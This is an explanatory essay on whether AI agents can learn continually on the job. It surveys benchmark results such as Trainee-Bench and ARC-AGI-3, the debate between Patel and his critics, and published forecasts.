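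The gain from feedback is also a poor measure of lasting improvement. If an accountant hears that the tax section of her report is wrong and fixes it, she has improved that report, but we can't tell whether she has learned anything until she writes next month's. Some of the agents' corrections may have become notes that helped later, but the comparison doesn't separate that benefit from the advantage of a second try. For Qwen 3.8 Max, revisions raised the number of passes at the first three levels and made no difference at the last two. *Continual Learning Exam* suggests isolating learning by resetting the agent's notes before each ladder and comparing the results, but it doesn't report such a run.

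Grading adds some uncertainty. An AI agent marks the submissions, and it agreed with human markers on 96.9% of individual requirements. The average level has 27 requirements, so if disagreements were independent, 57% of submissions would contain at least one. Most wouldn't change the result, because the submission had already failed another requirement. But a single grading mistake can fail a correct submission and block the remaining levels in its ladder.

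There are also no human scores to compare with the agents'. The professionals who wrote the tasks would presumably do well in their own field, but few people could pass ladders in chip design, accountancy and health care. An agent that scores 47.7% could therefore do much worse than a specialist in any one field, yet much better than any one person would across all 89 roles.

### A trainee's second day

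An earlier test, Trainee-Bench, produced a more discouraging result with older models. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, January 2026) describes the test, which places an agent in a simulated company as an intern. The agent has to attend meetings, audit transactions and find information that nobody has mentioned, sometimes by asking a colleague. A program fills in new names, files and figures each time, so the agent can't memorise answers.

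In the learning experiment, an agent worked through 50 sets of tasks, received feedback on what it had missed, and wrote lessons for itself. On the second day, it was given the same kinds of task with different details. Scores run from 0 to 1 and reflect the share of each task's checkpoints that the agent passed.

| Model | Tasks | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| | Easy | 0.61 | 0.50 |
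| | Hard | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | All | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| | Easy | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| | Hard | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Both models did worse overall after a day's experience. Fu and colleagues think the lessons misled them on easy tasks, because an agent that failed at one point on the first day often failed at a different point on the second. The agents improved slightly on hard tasks, where they had made more mistakes and so had more lessons to use. The experiment didn't compare agents with and without lessons on the same day, so a slightly harder second day could also explain the overall drop.

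Hints from people helped far more than the agents' own lessons. On a group of hard tasks, human hints raised GPT-4o's score from 0.24 to 0.83, whereas repeated rounds of learning from its own experience added 0.04. The model could evidently do much of the work once it knew the right approach, but it couldn't find that approach by itself or learn it from its failures.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025, so new tests are needed to know whether either result holds for current agents. The choice of model made a large difference in Fu and colleagues' results. Without any learning between days, GPT-4o completed 13% of tasks, while GLM-5, a newer Chinese model, completed 45%.

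### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of adaptation, changed greatly within six months. The test puts an agent into unfamiliar visual environments that it has to understand by acting in them. *Continual Learning Exam* lists it among the benchmarks whose later levels depend on what an agent learned in earlier ones. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that people can solve all of its environments.

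When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9% on a harness that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing context. The 37-point difference comes entirely from the software around the model.

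This is strong evidence against the view that a model with fixed weights can't work out new rules, though some of the rise may have other causes. Li and colleagues note that the test also depends on how well a model sees, and developers could train their models on similar games once the format was public. The improvement came from replacing one model with another, not from any single model getting better by playing. An agent that solves an environment and then loses what it learned there has adapted within a session but hasn't learned continually.

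### From hours of practice to months on a job

The best agents of late 2026 can learn a small set of unfamiliar rules in five or ten attempts, faster than an average student and about as fast as a good one. This is strong evidence that they learn something from experience. There is much less evidence for professional tasks, where no test has yet separated learning from existing skill and no one has published a comparison with people.

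None of these tests follows an agent through one real job for months. The longest run in *Continual Learning Exam* took about 102 working hours, or two and a half weeks at a normal office pace, and those hours were spread over 89 roles.

Short tests can't replace long ones, because the trend in an agent's performance can change later. The shopping models that judged their own work looked like good learners after seven days but had lost much of their skill after fourteen. Claude Sonnet 5's self-managed notes helped it with puzzles at first, then helped less as it kept rewriting them. A slope measured over five episodes would have missed both declines, and it would also miss the slow improvement of a person who seems lost for her first two months in a job but is indispensable by the end of the year.

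Experimenters could directly compare how an agent and a person learn by giving the same job for six months to a new employee, an agent, and a second copy of the agent whose memory they wiped every evening. The difference in performance between the two copies would measure what the agent had learned, and the employee's progress would be the standard for judging it. The employer would have to tolerate the wiped copy's mistakes for half a year, and the experimenters would need many such jobs before they could generalise. They would also have to use the same model throughout, even if its developer released a better one.

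## Whether a system must keep learning to surpass people

In a June 2025 essay, Patel argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, and that raw intelligence matters less. He had in mind the kind of employee who seems lost for two months but is indispensable by the end of the year. He rated language models five out of ten at tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips to post. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for about four paragraphs, then became good once it had his rewrites to work from. That improvement was lost when the session ended.

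Patel therefore still paid people for work a model could technically do. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that AI would automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stalled, because companies could easily collect the training data. But Patel thought that if progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

### The saxophone lesson

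Patel compares teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A child normally learns the instrument by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. In Patel's example, the teacher sends each student away at her first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel thinks no notes would be good enough, and that users can teach language models only in this way. He repeated the example in August 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, this time with an endless queue of students writing notes for each other. He concluded that the experience has to go into the brain at some point, which is close to Byrnes's view that notes can't replace years of learning.

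The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the original essay in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025). He pointed out that a model, unlike the student, can read hundreds of thousands of tokens of notes, search through far more, and write programs to help it. Its teacher can also restart it from the same state as often as he likes. Mowshowitz was confident that with enough work he could program a robot to play the saxophone almost perfectly. He thought the essay-writing problem was easier still, because Patel could save a set of his rewrites and give them to the model at the start of every session.

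The example works because the student is a beginner. A professional saxophonist can join a new band and play an unfamiliar arrangement the same evening from sheet music, which is just a set of written instructions. Such instructions can direct a skill that the player already has, even if they can't create one. A frozen model is like the professional in work that its training covered and like the beginner in other work, so how much it needs to keep learning depends on how much of a job requires skills it didn't learn in training.

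### Training skills in advance

AI companies try to make the second category as small as possible. They pay other firms to build practice environments in which a model learns skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this spending undermines the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close. He defines AGI as AI that could fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He wrote that there is no point in training all these skills beforehand if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

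Patel illustrated this with a conversation at a dinner. A biologist said she had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that his field could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the reply missed the point, because nobody would gain by building one training pipeline for the way this laboratory prepares its slides and another for its next small task. In his view, people are valuable because they don't need a separate training pipeline for each task.

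The biologist's case is persuasive, but the inference from the companies' spending is weaker. If a practice environment costs $1 million and brings in $200,000 a month, it pays for itself in five months. A company that expected a human-like learner in three years should still build the environment. The spending is therefore evidence only that companies don't expect such a learner within months. Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once and share the result among all copies, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

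Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him about continual learning in the November 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*. Sutskever said the idea of AGI went too far, because by that standard a human being isn't an AGI either. People lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning. He imagined releasing something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who would learn to be a programmer or a doctor. On this view, a system surpasses people when it can learn any job better than they can, even if it knows few of them at first.

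Patel softened his position in 2026. In December 2025, he had written that it was impossible to automate even a single job by training a fixed set of skills. In June, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he accepted that many of the tasks that engineers, analysts and accountants do are common enough to train in advance. The training can be extremely inefficient and still be profitable, because the company spreads its cost over billions of sessions. He added that some jobs had been predictable enough to automate long before modern AI.

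He still held his claim for jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day. He counted software engineering among them and said he would bet that demand for human engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026. In August, he again wrote that AI could not do whole jobs as competently as people if it carried only notes from one session to the next.

Even a small share of unfamiliar work can support this narrower claim. If a job involves 100 tasks a day and training covers 99% of them, an agent has only a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of getting through a day without meeting an unfamiliar one. It could not replace a person who works alone. But one person could handle the unfamiliar tasks for many agents, so the employer might still need far fewer people.

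### Whether scale and context are enough

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025), Nathan Lambert argues that Patel exaggerates the problem and that continual learning, as Patel describes it, doesn't matter for the path that AI is on. He calls it "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle so interesting that it distracts researchers from what works. Lambert already considers today's systems to be AGI, and thinks that larger systems with better context will end up doing something indistinguishable from human learning. He expects someone to solve continual learning eventually, but as a new type of AI rather than an improvement to present models.

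Patel's June 2026 essay contains a good argument against relying on size. By his estimate, a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while a frontier model trains on tens or hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. Larger models need less data for the same result, but only up to a point. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study of 2022 fitted a model's average error in predicting text, $L$, with a formula of this form:

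$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are about 0.34 and 0.28. When a developer balances $N$ and $D$ to get the lowest error for its computing budget, the middle term is $\beta/\alpha$, or about 0.82, times the last one. An infinitely large model would reduce the middle term to zero. The last term could then grow to 1.82 times its size without raising the total error, which would allow the developer to use less data by a factor of

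$$1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

Patel puts the factor at about ten. Both numbers are far smaller than 50,000, so size alone can't make a model as efficient in training as a person. However, the formula describes how a model learns during training, not how fast a finished model adapts to its input. The best agents of late 2026 learned invented games in five or ten attempts, about as fast as good students. The argument therefore counts against the first half of Lambert's view but not the second.

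Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended that second half on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He described in-context learning as a weaker and shorter-lived version of how people learn on the job. Combined with broad training, he said, it might be enough for a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning very large numbers of highly capable AI systems. As evidence, he said that programmers rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked at their company for a year, because it can read the whole codebase and learn from it what a new engineer might take six months to learn. Amodei's company sells these models, so he has an interest in saying that they already have most of what they need. Patel, the host, replied that programming is unusual because so much of what a newcomer must learn is written down.

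Judging by Patel's figures, the size of the context window does not seem to be the main obstacle. He estimates that people take in about 2,000 words an hour, so six months of full-time work, or 1,000 hours, would come to 2 million words, or about 2.7 million tokens. The largest windows hold one or two million. A harder problem is that nobody writes most of those words down, and much of what an editor learns from watching a video is not in words. When Patel raised the point that models do worse with very long inputs, Amodei called this an engineering problem, which may arise because developers train models on shorter inputs than the models are later given.

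In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen makes the more modest claim that continual learning is not obviously necessary for any *particular* goal. A mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model does, but the model can still find new results in it. The word "particular" limits the claim, because developers can train a model for a goal they can name in advance, but part of most jobs is dealing with things that nobody named in advance.

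### What frozen models have done

Results in mathematics support Lampinen. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch had corrected and shortened the set by then, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can hardly explain most of such a large rise.

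Persuasion is a less obvious case, because it seems to depend on experience with people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The champions and canvassers had learned by practising, so a system evidently doesn't have to learn on the job to beat people who did.

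Both tasks suit a frozen model. A mathematics problem contains everything the solver needs to know about it, and a canvasser usually knows nothing about the stranger who opens the door. Months of experience with one company would give an employee little advantage at either task.

Longer research projects have gone less well. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did similarly on one paper. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may be strict judges of rival answers to their own questions.

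OpenAI's agents also depend on people. In September 2026, the company said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that over half of the agents' successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range had needed human intervention. That share excludes failed tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the agents failed.

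### Whether missing continual learning explains the failures

If a person with the right education could do a task on her first day, an agent's failure at it can't be due to a lack of experience in the job. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose comments Mowshowitz reprinted, used this reasoning in 2025 when he noted that AI agents could not match software engineers who had three hours for a task. Three hours leave little time to learn a job, so he blamed the agents' poor agency and confusion. He thought something other than the inability to learn on the job limited agents on most useful tasks, though he accepted that this inability might be the limit for Patel's podcast work. Agents have since become much better at coding, so the example is out of date, but the reasoning still applies.

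Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents questions that the original authors had already worked through, presumably with some failed attempts. Another researcher in the field without that history might also have produced work that the authors would reject. To test whether the lack of that history explains the rejections, the experimenters would need to give the questions to such a researcher, or let the agents try again after reading the authors' objections.

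OpenAI's figure is ambiguous in a similar way. An engineer may intervene to tell an agent where the company keeps a dataset, which is local knowledge, or to stop it from pursuing a hopeless idea, which takes judgement. Researchers could use records of the interventions to distinguish these cases. An agent that needs the same correction every week is failing to learn, and memory would help it much more than an agent that needs a different correction each time.

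Sutskever's rival explanation is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. He also suspects that companies choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want models to do well on. Both points would help explain how a model could excel at hard mathematics problems and still disappoint as a researcher.

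Continual learning might not fix this. The Go program KataGo learned to stop an attack and then lost to slight variations of it. An office agent that generalised as poorly could collect corrections for a year and apply each one only to the exact case that prompted it. Greenblatt considers the gap a matter of degree and divides it into how reliably a system can judge its own work and how much it learns from each attempt. He says AI is improving at both.

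### Replacing the model

Scores on FrontierMath rose because developers replaced their models with newer ones. An employer can benefit from these replacements without any model learning on the job, because it gets a more capable model every few months. The developer can train each new version on information it has received since the last one, such as new software manuals or common mistakes in spreadsheets.

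Information that never leaves the firm, or that the developer leaves out of training, can't reach the new model this way. Examples include why a client got an exception last March and which jokes Patel's editors have learned to cut. The information that does reach the model arrives late. If a developer stops collecting data six months before each release and releases a new model every four months, the newest information in the latest model is always between six and ten months old. Testing and internal use can add to the delay. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June.

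The gap matters more for robots than for chatbots. Shibhansh Dohare, who led the work on loss of plasticity, told Transformer that many academics have all AI systems in mind when they discuss continual learning, while popular commentators think only of language models. A robot can face far more kinds of unexpected situations than a program that handles text, and developers can't anticipate the layout of every kitchen when they prepare a new release.

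Replacing a model is also an alternative to training its weights further. An adapter fits only the model it was trained with, so a firm that switches models has to train a new adapter. Patel compares the switch to firing an employee who has months of context and starting again with a new one. Suppose a firm's own copy of a model gains 2 points a month on the firm's work, and every four months a new model arrives that scores 10 points higher than the old one did before the firm trained it. By then the firm's copy has gained 8 points, so the firm switches and loses what its copy had learned. If each new model were only 5 points better, the firm would keep its trained copy. Continual learning therefore becomes less valuable the faster new models improve.

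Notes can remain usable after a switch to a new model, as they did when Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 used each other's, but the new model may treat them differently. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a saved note about apples that Claude ignored when it was irrelevant but Kimi K2.5 always brought up. The essay still predicts that notes and long contexts will become "quite useful" over 2026 and 2027.

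### Forecasts and what had happened by late 2026

Forecasts of when AI will learn continually differ by several years. The table includes one by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and replied to Patel's first essay.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 that AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | Even odds of the same by the end of 2028 |
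| Douglas | Late 2025 | Solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 |
| Patel | December 2025 | Probably an early version in 2026, but human level perhaps 5 to 10 years away |
| Amodei | February 2026 | A good chance of a solution within one or two years |

Two of the forecasts in the table were for 2026, when Douglas expected a satisfying solution and Patel expected only an early version. As far as is known, neither had arrived in the weights of any released frontier model, and in August Patel was still writing about what would change once continual learning came. Douglas has a better case if learning through notes counts, since agents had become good at learning small sets of rules. But "satisfying" still seems too strong, because nobody had shown these systems learning one job over several months.

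The lack of a breakthrough is weak evidence about who is right in the longer run, because both forecasts made it likely. If the chance of success were the same every year, Patel's forecast would imply an 86% chance of no solution by the end of 2026 ($0.5^{1.5/7}$), and Kokotajlo's would imply 74% ($0.5^{1.5/3.5}$).

It may also be hard to say when continual learning has been solved. Patel compares it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated impressively in 2020 and developers have been improving since. He expects one company to make a start and the others to copy it soon after. When he interviewed Amodei, Patel proposed the more concrete test of whether an AI video editor is as good as a human one after six months in the job. Amodei gave this about an even chance of happening within one to three years, and a chance of 95% or more within ten.

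Kokotajlo expects an earlier date mainly because he thinks AI will speed up the research. Once AI systems can do the work of the best programmers, and later of AI researchers, he thinks an idea that would have arrived in 2032 will arrive in 2028. Frozen models would then invent the method that lets their successors keep learning. Patel finds this very implausible because automated researchers without a child's basic learning ability would have to solve a problem that people have worked on for decades without success.

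Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* gives a reason to doubt that objection. AI's abilities are uneven, so when it first equals human researchers, it may still be worse at generalising and learning from few examples, but compensate by running more copies and thinking faster. Kirgis and colleagues ran a small test of that possibility. In mid-2026, their agents could do the engineering but could not yet produce research that the people who knew the questions best would accept.
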